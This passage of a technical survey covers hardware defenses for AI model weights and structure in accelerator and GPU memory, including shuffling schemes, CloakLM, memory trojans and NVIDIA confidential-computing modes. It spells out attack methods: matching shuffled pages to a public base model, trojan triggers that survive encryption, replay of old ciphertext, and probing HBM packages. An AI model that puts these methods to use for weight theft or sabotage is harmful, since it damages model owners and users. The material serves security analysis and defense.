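Liu and colleagues tested the design by simulating four image networks with four to eight layers. Without protection, the attacker had to solve at most nine sets of equations and was left with one to eight possible structures. With all three measures, both counts grew by a roughly constant factor each time the number of shuffled addresses doubled, and the chart for the deepest network has a scale that goes up to 10²⁰ structures. Shuffling up to 64 addresses per boundary added 4.5% to the memory accesses on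 average. Shuffling up to 512 added 39% on average and 88% in the worst case.

The relative overhead shrinks in bigger networks, because the number of shuffled addresses stays the same while the layers grow. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage over ORAM, but it also weakens the protection. Their model assigns one address to each number, so two shuffles of 512 addresses leave the size of a layer's output uncertain by at most about a thousand. AlexNet's third convolution layer writes 64,896 numbers. If the attacker guesses that each channel of the output is 13 by 13 and that the number of channels is a multiple of 16, as is common, the possible sizes are 2,704 apart, so only the correct one falls within the uncertain range.

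### How attackers remove the noise

The figure of 10²⁰ applies to one attack, which Liu and colleagues adapted themselves from the 2018 method. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) report breaking this design and five others with different methods. They needed at most 60,000 runs of a network, which they estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip.

Against the Maryland design, the attacker tracks what happens to data after the chip writes it. In one example, a layer makes 1,568 real writes and 784 dummy ones. The next layer never reads the dummy data, so the attacker can exclude it. Shuffling also leaves the average time between writing and reading a piece of data unchanged, and that average depends on the layer's size. Where a design adds random traffic, the attacker runs the network many times and averages the measurements. If the average amount of noise is a constant built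 into the chip, an insider may leak it, and the attacker can then subtract it. The attacker can also narrow the remaining possibilities using common patterns in the layer sizes of published networks.

Che and Wang had tried to prevent this kind of filtering. DNNCloak splits each layer into sublayers and makes each one read and rewrite its predecessor's output, so that the bus shows many false boundaries. It also keeps a random share of the output on the die to disguise the sizes. With an average of 32 sublayers per layer, the number of possible structures for AlexNet rises from 24 to about 10¹³, and memory time increases by 26% on average over four networks. (Che and Wang's headline result, a 14% reduction, comes from also deleting 40% of the weights, which would speed up an unprotected chip too.)

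Shrivastava and Sarangi spot the false boundaries by noticing that some rewritten addresses still contain the same data. They say this also works on encrypted data, but it requires identical data to produce identical ciphertext. In counter mode with a new version number for every write, as in MgX, the ciphertext changes even when the data doesn't, so an attacker can't use this clue.

Shrivastava and Sarangi's own design compresses the activations before writing them and packs the result into bins with random gaps. The attacker then sees traffic multiplied by an unknown factor, with noise added. They calculate that this multiplies the number of possible structures by about 10⁷⁰, even after the attacker has filtered out as much noise as possible. But how well data compresses depends on the data, so the traffic now varies with the user's input, whereas GuardNN relies on traffic that does not.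 They recognize the problem for the first few layers, where an attacker who knows the input could estimate the compression, and they add random data there.

### CloakLM and rented GPUs

The designs described so far protect a network's structure and rely on encryption for the weights. *Preventing Neural Network Model Exfiltration in Machine Learning Hardware Accelerators* (Isakov, Bu and colleagues, 2018) first proposed scrambling as a substitute for encryption, to save power. *CloakLM* applies the idea to large language models on existing GPUs, using only software.

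CloakLM is for a company that runs its model on GPUs in someone else's datacenter. It trusts the host machine, including its operating system, hypervisor, GPU drivers and firmware, whereas GuardNN trusts only the accelerator. CloakLM's attackers are outside the host and might use another computer in the datacenter to copy the GPU's memory, reach that memory through another GPU on the same network, or tap PCIe, the link between the host and the GPU. In each case they get raw bytes without the page tables, which record where each piece of a tensor lies. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode restricts access to GPU memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, so the CloakLM paper describes the two approaches as complementary.

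CloakLM has three layers of defense. The first fills the idle capacity of the PCIe link with meaningless transfers, which slows down anyone copying memory over it. In tests, this raised the time to extract 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. The second loads the model's layers in random order, so that someone watching the link can't infer their sequence. The third scatters the model across physical memory in 2-megabyte pages and can reshuffle them while the model runs.

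The third layer had the clearest effect on the memory layout. The share of address ranges that occupied contiguous physical pages fell from 91.41% to 2.38% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 95.57% to 1.57% for a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion weights. A shuffle took about 1.6 seconds per GPU. The team measured no slowdown in ordinary operation, and overall performance remained stable with one shuffle every 1,500 steps. Loading took about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte longer because the model has to cross the congested link.

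To test security, the team copied GPU memory and tried to reconstruct the model from it. The attacker knew the model's architecture and one correct pair of input and output. The attacker grouped adjacent pages into segments and tried different orders of the segments until the model gave the right output. With the default layout, this recovered models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it did not recover even a 64-megabyte model in the same time. That model fills only 32 pages, but they can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

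For the PCIe attack, the team recorded the transfers in software and replayed them as a probe would have seen them, instead of tapping a real link. Loading the layers in random order cut the accuracy of a reconstructed two-class image classifier from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing.

The CloakLM paper wrongly describes its test cards, NVIDIA's L40S, as having 46 gigabytes of HBM. NVIDIA's datasheet and HPE's *NVIDIA L40S 48GB PCIe Accelerator* both list 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. The error doesn't affect the measured results, since the software shuffles pages the same way on both kinds of memory. But the tests involved no GPU with HBM, and the copies came through the driver and PCIe, so the tests offer no evidence about an attacker who reads the memory chips directly.

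Such an attacker could probably undo the shuffle by watching addresses. The GPU reads the layers one after another to generate a token, so the roughly 200 pages of each Llama layer would appear together on the memory bus, in layer order. A malicious circuit inside the memory could detect the same pattern. The slower PCIe link is also only a modest obstacle to theft, because a deployed model stays in memory long enough for an attacker to wait eight minutes.

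### Matching shuffled pages to a public model

CloakLM describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and aims to make reconstruction cost more than training an equivalent model. Whether it does depends on what the attacker can learn from the pages themselves. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B fills about 7,600 pages of 2 megabytes, which can be ordered in 7,600 factorial ways. Specifying one order takes about 87,000 bits, while an AES key has 128 or 256, so the shuffle looks far stronger than encryption by that measure.

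The comparison is misleading because an attacker can check one page at a time. Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama on its own data and runs the result under CloakLM. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the attacker can download the public Llama, cut it into pages the same way, and compare each stolen page with each public one. That takes 7,600 × 7,600, or about 58 million, comparisons.

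The attacker can compare two pages using only 1,000 weights from the same positions in each. The correlation will be close to zero for unrelated pages, typically within 0.03 either way, and near 1 for a page and its fine-tuned version. All 58 million comparisons require about 58 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Each match gives the page's place in the model, so the attacker never has to search through possible orders. By contrast, an attacker who has correctly guessed half the bits of an AES key gets no sign of it.

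CloakLM tests only the search through possible orders, not this kind of matching. Reshuffling wouldn't prevent the matching, because it moves pages without changing their contents. If the page boundaries fall in different places in the public copy, the attacker must also try various offsets, which adds work but leaves the attack practical.

DNNCloak also includes a scheme that is vulnerable to matching against a related public model. To avoid encrypting all the weights, Che and Wang shuffle the weights within each small filter and encrypt only the record of their original positions. In their tests, an attacker who retrained the network did no better than with full encryption, but that attacker had no related public model. An attacker who had one could sort the nine weights of a 3-by-3 filter by size and match them to the public filter's weights in the same order. Most would be matched correctly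 if fine-tuning had changed them little.

Matching fails if the pages are encrypted with AES, because ciphertext has no correlation with the public weights. It also fails if the company trained its model from scratch and never released a related one, or retrained a public model so heavily that little similarity remains. The attacker would then have to rely on weaker clues, such as the typical size of the weights in each kind of tensor, and nobody has published a test of how well those would work. A company could also reorder the neurons within each layer before deployment, which moves the weights to different positions without changing the model's answers. That would defeat a position-by-position comparison, though the attacker could still try to match whole columns of weights by their direction, as in the attacks on disguised weights.

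## Whether these protections defeat memory trojans

Encryption with authentication tags should keep a memory trojan from stealing a model's weights or steering its answers, as long as the trojan handles only encrypted data and the version numbers stay on the compute die. It can't keep the trojan from shutting the accelerator down. This is an inference, because no published study appears to have tested a memory trojan against an accelerator with encrypted and authenticated memory. In their survey, Lee and colleagues discuss memory encryption as a defense against probes and bit flips, and treat trojans as a separate problem with separate defenses.

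### How the published trojans work

*Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a trojan in the memory controller, the circuit on the accelerator's die that turns read and write requests into commands for the DRAM. Chip designers often buy this circuit from another company, and the paper assumes that this supplier is the attacker. The trojan receives the address, type and contents of every request, but the attacker has no information about the model.

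The trojan ruins an image classifier's answers once someone shows the classifier a certain picture. To check each picture, the trojan has to find it in the memory traffic, and for AlexNet the picture makes up only about 1.2% of that traffic. The trojan finds it by counting reads and writes. A burst of writes marks the end of a layer. The last layers of an image classifier read a very large number of weights and write very few results, while the first layer reads few weights and writes many results. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, set the threshold at 2,000: if the ratio of reads to writes drops by more than that factor from one layer to the next, a new picture is coming. Between other layers, the factor is mostly below 2.

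The trigger picture is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at different scales. Each memory request carries 64 bytes, or a square of 8 by 8 pixels. The trojan converts every pixel to black or white, keeps one square as a reference and compares later squares with it. A square counts as similar if 57 of its 64 pixels match, and the trojan activates after enough similar squares. The trigger still worked at least 89% of the time after cropping, rotation or blurring. Of 1.28 million ordinary photographs, 0.02% activated the trojan by accident, and none did when it used two reference squares.

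The 2019 and 2020 trojans alter the data that a network processes and leave its weights unchanged. Once triggered, the 2019 trojan sets a random share of each layer's outputs to zero as the chip writes them to memory. Zeroing 30% of the outputs of the convolution layers cut the accuracy of a ResNet classifier by 95%. The 2020 version can also force a particular wrong answer. It inserts a stored patch of 16 by 16 pixels into the picture and blanks out the surrounding area. The attacker has optimized this patch to look like a chosen object to many classifiers. Classifiers gave the attacker's answer more than 80% of the time if the attacker had used them to design the patch, and more than 60% of the time otherwise.

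The zeroing trojan's circuit takes up 807 square micrometers, or 0.09% of the memory controller, and the patch trojan's takes up 2,161, or 0.24%. Each is less than 0.001% of the area of a chip like Google's first TPU. These figures come from design software, and the team emulated the attacks in software without manufacturing a chip.

A trojan can also sit in the DRAM itself. In *TrappeD*, Nagarajan, De and colleagues (2020) simulated one whose trigger is a capacitor that charges slightly whenever the chip accesses a chosen row of memory. The trojan switches on after 1,837 accesses in quick succession. It can briefly connect two rows, which copies one into the other, or raise the voltage on a row's control line so that its cells lose their contents. The trigger takes up 43 square micrometers, about 0.00005% of a typical memory chip. In an emulated processor, a program used the row copying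 to read a secret number at an address it had no permission to read. However, the emulation had only the copying circuit in the DRAM, with the access counter in the processor's cache.

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues altered weights, which neither of these teams tried. They put a trojan in the part of a commercial Xilinx accelerator that loads weights into on-chip memory, and ran it on a real reprogrammable chip. After deployment, the attacker obtains the model, works out a small set of changes and programs them into the trojan. The trojan then replaces 30 weights as the accelerator loads them from certain addresses. With these changes, the network classified stop signs that carried a small marker as right-of-way signs 78% of the time, and its accuracy on other signs stayed about the same.

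### Five premises

The argument that encrypted memory defeats such trojans has five premises:

1. The trojan must recognize a trigger in the data it receives.
2. It must find the weights, or whatever else it is supposed to change.
3. Its change must have the effect that the attacker chose.
4. The changed data must pass verification.
5. The trojan sits outside the trust boundary, so it handles only encrypted data.

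Each premise has exceptions, and some of them matter more than others.

### Triggers that encryption doesn't hide

The idea of disabling trojans by scrambling their input is older than neural network accelerators. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) proposed circuits that scramble data inside a processor so that hidden backdoors never receive their trigger.

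Memory encryption has the same effect on the fractal trigger. In ciphertext, each black-or-white pixel has about a one in two chance of matching the reference, so the probability that at least 57 of 64 match is about 4 in 100 billion. The trojan needs many matching squares, but a 224 by 224 color picture fills about 2,350 memory requests, so at most one picture in 11 million would contain even one.

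Simpler triggers fail under encryption because random matches set them off. *HAMLOCK* (2025) combines a trojan with a tampered model so that the circuit only has to compare a few bits. If it compares 16 bits of ciphertext, a random match will occur about once every 131 kilobytes of traffic. The trojan would go off so often that a factory test with encryption on would probably expose it.

Encryption has to be randomized for this to work. Under AES-XTS, an attacker could submit the same request ten times in a row, and a trojan that compares each write with the memory's old contents would detect the repeated ciphertext. Counter mode prevents the ciphertext from repeating.

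The larger exception is a trigger that isn't in the data. The capacitor in the DRAM trojan responds only to the number of accesses, which encryption doesn't change. An outsider may be able to cause those accesses through a language model by repeating one rare word 2,000 times in a prompt. The accelerator may then fetch the same row of the embedding table 2,000 times, unless it keeps the row on the die. Reading the whole table for every lookup would hide which word the user typed and also remove this trigger. An attacker could still send requests in a rhythm of bursts and pauses, which only a constant rate of memory traffic would conceal.

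A trojan can also activate after a set time. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Microprocessor Security Threats Disabled with Hardware Backdoor Detection* lists measuring time as one way to trigger a hidden circuit. A trojan in DRAM can measure time by counting refresh commands, which the chip needs regularly because its cells leak charge. A DDR4 chip receives one about every 7.8 microseconds, so a 42-bit counter is large enough to count for a year.

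The patent *System and Methods for Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2015) proposes a different remedy for each kind of trigger: encrypting data to hide trigger values, reordering instructions to break up trigger sequences, and resetting the hardware before any timer can run longer than it did during testing. If a memory module has passed a one-week test, its owner would cut the power at least once a week. Reloading 140 gigabytes of weights afterward takes about three seconds at 50 gigabytes per second. But some trojans would keep their count through a reset. Nagarajan and colleagues mention an earlier trigger made from resistive memory, which retains its state without power.

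Encryption therefore removes the most convenient triggers, but a patient attacker can use others, and a trojan that only copies data needs no trigger.

### Finding the target by its access pattern

A trojan can still find the weights when they are encrypted, because the address and type of each memory request stay readable. The first half of the 2019 trojan, which locates each new image, would run unchanged on an encrypted accelerator, although the trojan could no longer read the image's contents.

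Zhao and colleagues name oblivious RAM as the defense against their trojan because it would hide whether each request is a read or a write, but they consider its overhead impractical. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) repeats that judgment.

A measure with much less overhead would defeat this particular trojan. If the accelerator added one dummy write for every 100 reads, traffic would increase by 1% and no layer's ratio of reads to writes could exceed 100. The ratio could then drop by a factor of 2,000 only if the next layer wrote 20 times as much as it read. This follows from the published threshold, but nobody has tested it. It also depends on the attacker not having anticipated the measure, since another trojan might count how often the same addresses are accessed.

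Targeted changes to weights require more precision. The trojan built by Warnecke and colleagues identifies a load by its starting address and then replaces particular 16-byte lines within it. They point out that permuting the weights on their way to the accelerator would make the trojan miss those lines. The chip would have to vary the order in which it reads the weights. If it changed only their addresses in memory, a trojan could still find the same line by counting reads from the start of the layer.

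Also, a trojan in a single memory chip can tamper with only a slice of every tensor, because memory systems spread neighboring addresses over several chips to read them in parallel. The attacker would have to find harmful changes within that slice. This rules out some attacks but probably not all, since changing 30 weights was enough to make a network misread a stop sign.

### Chosen effects and random damage

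If a trojan writes its 16-by-16 patch over ciphertext, the chip decrypts the patch into noise. With counter-mode encryption, the trojan could instead place the patch by flipping ciphertext bits, but it would need the exact values of the pixels already there, which differ from one camera image to the next.

Weights are more vulnerable because they stay the same. In counter mode, an attacker who knows the old weights can program the trojan with bit differences instead of new values. With 8-bit weights and 32-bit addresses, a list of 30 changes takes 1,200 bits. The attacker can't write this list into encrypted memory as ordinary data, but could signal it through the timing of 1,200 requests. Counter mode without tags would then offer no protection against an attacker who has the original model. If the company keeps its model secret and encrypts it everywhere, the attacker can't calculate the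 changes.

A trojan can do random damage without any of this knowledge. Its simplest attack is to zero part of the data. If the data is encrypted without tags, zeroing the ciphertext produces random numbers after decryption instead of zeros. For 16-bit floating-point numbers this is probably worse than the original attack, because zeros only remove information, while a random number may be large enough to dominate the layer's output.

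### Getting past the check

A tag detects both kinds of change, because the trojan has practically no chance of guessing the right tag for its altered data.

Replay requires no guessing, and a DRAM trojan is unusually well suited to it because a memory chip is almost entirely storage. The row-copying circuit that Nagarajan and colleagues designed could save a row in an unused part of the chip and restore it later. If it also saved the tags, the restored data would pass any check that doesn't include a version number.

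By replaying old ciphertext, a memory trojan could carry out a targeted attack without knowing the plaintext. For example, a car's accelerator might encrypt camera frames with AES-XTS and add tags that cover only the ciphertext and the address. The trojan could save a frame while the road is empty and later return it in place of the current one, so that the network finds no obstacle. On a server, the trojan could restore weights that the company had replaced because of a safety problem. Version numbers computed on the die prevent both attacks.

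Copying also fails as a way to steal data. If the trojan copies a victim's encrypted row to an address that the attacker's program can read, the integrity check fails, as it does in any relocation attack. In a design without tags, the program gets only noise. If the attacker can read that part of memory without decryption, the attacker gets only ciphertext.

In designs that check a whole layer or model at once, altered data reaches the arithmetic units before the chip detects it. In a mixture-of-experts model, that data can change which weights the chip fetches next. A trojan can also exploit XORed tags that cancel when a layer reads the same altered block twice. It receives every read request, so it can return the correct block the first time and the altered one on the next two. Checking small blocks before use prevents both problems.

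### Which side of the cipher the trojan is on

The best-known memory trojans violate the assumption that the trojan sits outside the trust boundary. Zhao and colleagues tampered with the memory controller, which is part of the compute die. GuardNN and similar designs trust that die entirely, so their guarantees don't cover a trojan there.

Whether these protections work depends on where the chip encrypts. If the cipher is between the memory controller and the pins, a trojan in the controller has access to readable data. When the chip writes a layer's output, the trojan can zero part of it before encryption, and the tag will be correct for the zeroed data. When the chip reads, the trojan can insert its patch after the tag is checked. The same holds for the loading circuit in *Evil from Within*, where Warnecke and colleagues note that cryptographic checks on the model can't detect their attack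 because the model never changes outside the accelerator.

If the cipher and the tag check sit between the on-chip memory and the controller, the controller handles only ciphertext, and a trojan in it can do little more than a probe on the bus could. This placement doesn't change how much data the chip encrypts, but it matters to any company that buys its controller from a supplier. SEAL puts an AES engine inside each memory controller. If one supplier delivers the engine and controller as a single block, encryption gives no assurance against that supplier.

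Moving the cipher doesn't protect against trojans deeper in the die. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026), for example, assumes that a foundry or supplier alters the multiply-and-add circuits so that they wear out early and produce errors. A trojan in the cipher circuit could also leak the key.

The table compares five positions for a trojan in an accelerator that checks small blocks before use and computes version numbers on the die.

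| Position | Data the trojan receives | Particular advantage | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM die | Ciphertext, for its own slice of memory | Ample storage for old data | Record accesses, cause errors, stop responding |
| HBM base die | Ciphertext, for a whole stack | Room for complex logic, and all of the stack's traffic | The same, with a fuller record of accesses |
| Bus | Ciphertext, for the channels it touches | Someone can add it after manufacture | The same, for those channels |
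| Memory controller, ciphertext side | Ciphertext, for its channels | Can delay or reorder requests on the die | The same, for those channels |
| Memory controller, data side | Readable data | Acts before encryption and after the check | Carry out all the published controller attacks |

The HBM base die is the most attractive place for a trojan outside the compute die. A trojan there can follow the order of requests across the whole stack, which one in a single DRAM die can't, and a base die made in a modern logic process has room for circuits to analyze them. On a GPU with six stacks, a trojan in one base die would miss about five sixths of the traffic. But if the weights are spread evenly over the stacks, each stack is read on the same schedule, so one stack probably reveals most of the network's structure.

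### What each protection prevents

The next table applies to a trojan in any position except the controller on the data side, the only place where it doesn't handle the data as stored in memory. "Hidden layout" means secret addresses that are reshuffled regularly, and "tags" includes version numbers computed on the die.

| Protection | Reading the weights | Targeted change | Random damage | Shutdown |
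|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Hidden layout alone | Possible, but the pieces are out of order | Harder, unless the order of reads reveals the target | Possible | Possible |
| Encryption alone | Prevented | Possible in counter mode if the attacker knows the old weights, and by replay with AES-XTS | Possible | Possible |
| Encryption with tags | Prevented | Detected | Detected | Possible |
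| All together | Prevented, and less of the network's structure leaks | Detected | Detected | Possible |

Hiding the layout gives the least protection on its own. If the company fine-tuned a public model, an attacker can undo the shuffling by matching the pieces to that model. Shuffling also doesn't change the data within each piece, so a trigger small enough to fit in one memory request still works. Lee and colleagues describe a defense that shuffles the pixels and blocks of an input image and remaps the pixel values, but they note that it doesn't stop triggers that only check for a certain value.

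Hiding the layout is more useful when combined with encryption and tags. It makes access-count triggers harder to reach and hides information about the user's words and the choice of experts from the trojan, but it adds no protection against shutdown.

### A detected change still stops the computation

When a tag check fails, the chip must not use the data. This prevents the trojan's change from causing a wrong answer, but the user gets no answer until the chip recovers. Nagarajan and colleagues' voltage manipulation would be enough to cause such a failure. In their simulation, raising a row's control voltage from −0.2 to 0.3 volts made 4.8% of its cells lose their data within 5 milliseconds, and raising it to 0.4 volts increased the share to 43.6%.

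Authentication tags even make it easier for a trojan to shut down the accelerator. A neural network usually tolerates a few random bit flips, but a single flipped bit makes a tag check fail. Error-correcting codes repair one or two wrong bits before the check, so the trojan may have to flip three.

The owner can often recover from one such failure. The chip can read the block again, in case the error was temporary, or reload the weights into other memory. If the same module keeps failing, a technician can replace it. But trojans inserted at the factory would be in every module of a batch, and if they count refresh commands, modules that started together will fail at about the same time. Spares from the same batch would not help. A datacenter could mix memory from different manufacturers, although only three supply nearly all HBM.

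Occasional errors could do more harm than an obvious breakdown. Suppose 10,000 accelerators train a model together, and a trojan in each one corrupts a single block once a month. Each accelerator would look only slightly unreliable, but the group would have a failure every 4.3 minutes on average. If the operators save the model every 10 minutes and restart from the last copy after every failure, they would have about a 10% chance of reaching the next save without a failure. They would have to save much more often or find a way to repair single blocks. A failed tag also doesn't show whether a trojan or an ordinary memory fault caused it, so the operators might spend months looking for a defect.

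If the embedding table lies at known addresses, a trojan can also halt the accelerator only when a user types a certain word, without decrypting anything. Reading the whole table for every lookup would prevent this.

Tags don't detect delay. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* lists stealthy long-term degradation among the threats to language-model accelerators, and a trojan could cause it by delaying some responses. The data would still be correct, so every check would pass. The owner could notice the delay only by comparing the memory's speed with that of other modules, preferably from another manufacturer.

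## Why datacenter GPUs treat memory inside the package as trusted

Encryption and authentication tags on the compute die would keep a trojan in an HBM stack from reading a model or changing it undetected. The datacenter GPUs that run most large AI models don't protect their memory this way, but they do offer a confidential-computing mode that shuts out the operator of the host machine and encrypts data on its way to and from the GPU. NVIDIA's H100, the first commercial GPU with such a mode, keeps weights, activations and key-value caches unencrypted inside its package. NVIDIA justifies this mainly by the difficulty of reaching wires in a sealed package, which protects much better against a thief with a probe than against a dishonest supplier who puts a trojan in the memory.

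### How the H100's confidential mode works

A customer who rents an H100 in this mode also needs an AMD or Intel processor that can run a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and hides it from the host's operating system and administrators. The customer's software runs in the virtual machine and sends the heavy computation to the GPU.

NVIDIA adapted the H100's compute protected region, which holds the customer's code and data, from a GPU feature for playing Hollywood films. That feature could set aside a region of memory for decoded frames, and only the display engine could send data out of it. On the H100, firewalls block the host from reading the protected region over PCIe and other GPUs from reading it over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. A compute unit that has accessed the region can no longer access memory outside it. Only a few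 engines can move data in or out of the region, and they must encrypt whatever they take out.

To test what the host can see, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, read all 4.2 million addresses in the window through which a host normally controls an H100. About 8% of the addresses returned a value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did in confidential mode, where nearly all the others returned zero. NVIDIA doesn't document what those 1,042 addresses do, and Gu and colleagues urge the company to explain why they need to stay open.

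The processor blocks the GPU from reading the confidential virtual machine's memory, so the GPU and the virtual machine exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can access. To load a model, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts the ciphertext in the buffer with an authentication tag. A copy engine on the GPU fetches both, checks the tag and decrypts the weights into the protected region. Results return the same way. The driver also encrypts and signs the programs and commands it sends to the GPU.

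The driver and the GPU agree on a new secret at the start of a session and derive all their keys from it, including 32 for the GPU's eight copy engines. Each channel has its own counter, which increases with every transfer. If someone on the PCIe link replays an old message, the GPU checks it with a newer counter value, so the tag doesn't match. The link therefore has confidentiality, integrity and freshness. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) warns that transfers fail once a counter runs out. The failure is inconvenient but safe, because restarting the counter under the same key would reuse encryption pads.

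Gu and colleagues found smaller leaks on the link. The driver encrypts the instructions it sends to one of the GPU's control processors, but not the bookkeeping data that goes with them. A hostile host can use this data to see when commands run, and might be able to alter it to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. How long large transfers take also reveals something about their size. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data too.

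Before sending any secrets, the customer's software requests an attestation report from the GPU. This check is reliable only if nobody has stolen a signing key. When the customer's session ends, the GPU's firmware erases the memory before the next customer uses the GPU.

Data is no longer encrypted once it is in the protected region. The firewalls on the compute die control requests from outside. The HBM stacks are behind these firewalls, and the compute die sends them everything unencrypted.

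### NVIDIA's reasons for not encrypting HBM

In its introduction to the H100's confidential mode, NVIDIA writes that HBM "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools" and that the GPU therefore doesn't encrypt it. Such tools include interposers like the one Chuang and colleagues used against DDR5 servers. An interposer needs a socket or at least a connection on the circuit board, and HBM has neither.

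Speed is the other consideration. NVIDIA makes the remark in a list of things, including arithmetic, that run as fast in confidential mode as outside it. Only traffic that leaves the GPU slows down, and language models that fit on one GPU send little of it. Timing may also have mattered, because NVIDIA's engineers requested the confidential computing features late in the H100's development, when adding a cipher to every memory channel would have been a major change.

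NVIDIA also lists physical attacks and replay among the threats that the H100's confidential computing mode covers. This is accurate for the PCIe link, but it holds for HBM only if attackers use everyday tools. The GPU also cannot detect when an HBM stack returns old data.

Gu and colleagues also describe the threat model as excluding attacks that open the package to probe its internal wiring or HBM, because the dense layers make such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

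NVIDIA's rule is to trust whatever is inside the GPU package. AMD and Intel apply a similar rule to their server processors, which encrypt DRAM because it sits on separate modules. By this rule, a GPU with memory on the circuit board needs memory encryption, and NVIDIA has added it to at least one such product.

### What each generation encrypts

Announcements of new GPUs often mention encryption without specifying whether it covers links or memory. On an encrypted link, the chips at both ends have the key, and the receiving chip decrypts the data before using or storing it, so a GPU with encrypted links can still store every weight in readable form. With encrypted memory, only the compute die has the key, and the DRAM holds ciphertext.

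The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has GDDR7 memory on the circuit board, and NVIDIA states in its August 2025 release notes that the GPU encrypts its traffic with this external memory. The data presumably stays encrypted in memory, because ordinary DRAM chips can't decrypt it. NVIDIA mentions neither authentication tags nor version numbers for this memory, so a customer can't assume that the GPU would detect altered or old data.

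The entry for the B200, a datacenter GPU of the same Blackwell generation with HBM in its package, is worded almost identically. It describes the same bounce buffer and the same limit of one GPU per virtual machine, but it doesn't mention memory encryption. The omission suggests, but doesn't prove, that the B200 leaves its HBM unencrypted, since memory encryption is a selling point and NVIDIA had no obvious reason to mention it only for the cheaper product.

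Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100, a close relative of the B200, introduces encryption of both HBM and NVLink. They cite no source and couldn't test the claim because no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* states that HBM on both Hopper, the H100's generation, and Blackwell holds weights as plaintext, and that the GPU only controls who may read them. Its team didn't test a Blackwell GPU either, but the paper's description fits NVIDIA's documentation, which contains no support for the claim by Chrapek and colleagues. The B200's HBM is probably unencrypted, and customers should assume so until NVIDIA says otherwise.

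CloakLM attributes the lack of encryption to the prohibitive overhead it would add to every memory access. The RTX PRO 6000 makes this doubtful as a general rule, because NVIDIA evidently found the overhead of encrypting that GPU's memory acceptable. The memory moves about 1.6 terabytes per second, roughly half as much as the H100's.

According to NVIDIA's release notes, the Hopper mode that gives eight GPUs to one virtual machine leaves NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. CloakLM states that NVLink connections within a confidential domain are encrypted, which is incorrect for this mode. The traffic crosses the circuit board and passes through separate switch chips, so the argument about sealed packages doesn't apply to it. This affects anyone with a large model, such as a 70-billion-parameter model whose 140 gigabytes of weights don't fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes. When the owner splits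 such a model across several GPUs, the GPUs exchange activations over NVLink that reveal information about users' requests.

The next generation, Vera Rubin, closes this gap. Its NVL72 system combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA says confidential computing now covers the whole rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes every bus as encrypted in transit, naming the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink domain. SiliconANGLE (2026) similarly reports encryption of data travelling between GPUs and CPUs. These descriptions all concern links. Taken literally, "every bus" could include the wires between a GPU and its HBM, but none of the descriptions mentions encrypting the data stored in the HBM.

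| Product | Memory | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs | Data in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | HBM in the package | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Readable |
| B200 | HBM in the package | Encrypted | No multi-GPU confidential mode in August 2025 | Probably readable |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | GDDR7 on the board | Encrypted | No multi-GPU confidential mode in August 2025 | Encrypted, with no documented tags |
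| Vera Rubin NVL72 | HBM4 in the package | Encrypted | Encrypted | No documented encryption |

Datacenter GPUs rely on the package to protect stored weights. This approach assumes that attackers can't probe a finished package, that they can't replace a memory stack unnoticed, and that the stack wasn't already compromised when the manufacturer installed it.

### Probing a finished package

It is reasonable to assume that most attackers can't probe memory inside the package. An H100 moves data to and from its memory over 5,120 wires, which are far too small and too close together for ordinary probes. An attacker would have to open the package, reach the wires without breaking them, and keep the GPU running at full speed while recording. Removing the memory stacks and reading them elsewhere is hard too, because DRAM loses its contents soon after the power goes off unless the attacker keeps it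 very cold.

The risk of destroying the chip is a weaker deterrent than it seems. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 and the cost of training and fine-tuning a large model at tens of millions of dollars. At those prices, an attacker who ruined 20 GPUs while practicing would have spent $600,000, far less than the cost of developing the model.

An attacker also doesn't need to record all the wires at once, because during inference the GPU reads the same weights again for every token or batch of tokens. Someone who could record 64 wires at a time would need 80 probe positions to cover the whole interface. Moving a probe that often would be very difficult, but the attacker could then piece together the readable data. With memory encryption, the same effort would yield only ciphertext.

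Attestation wouldn't reveal that someone had opened the package. The H100's report contains up to 64 measurements, which are hashes of firmware and settings. If the compute die still worked after the package was opened, it would have its identity key and the right firmware, so its report would pass verification. A dishonest datacenter operator could therefore tamper with a GPU in a laboratory and install it afterward.

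Estimates of how hard an attack is can become outdated, as Chuang and colleagues showed by recording DDR5 traffic with cheap equipment. HBM currently has no comparable shortcut because it has no socket where an attacker could insert a board. For the next few years, probing a package is probably realistic only for a well-funded laboratory. A company can accept that risk if its concern is ordinary thieves, but perhaps not if it is worried about governments.

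### Replacing a stack

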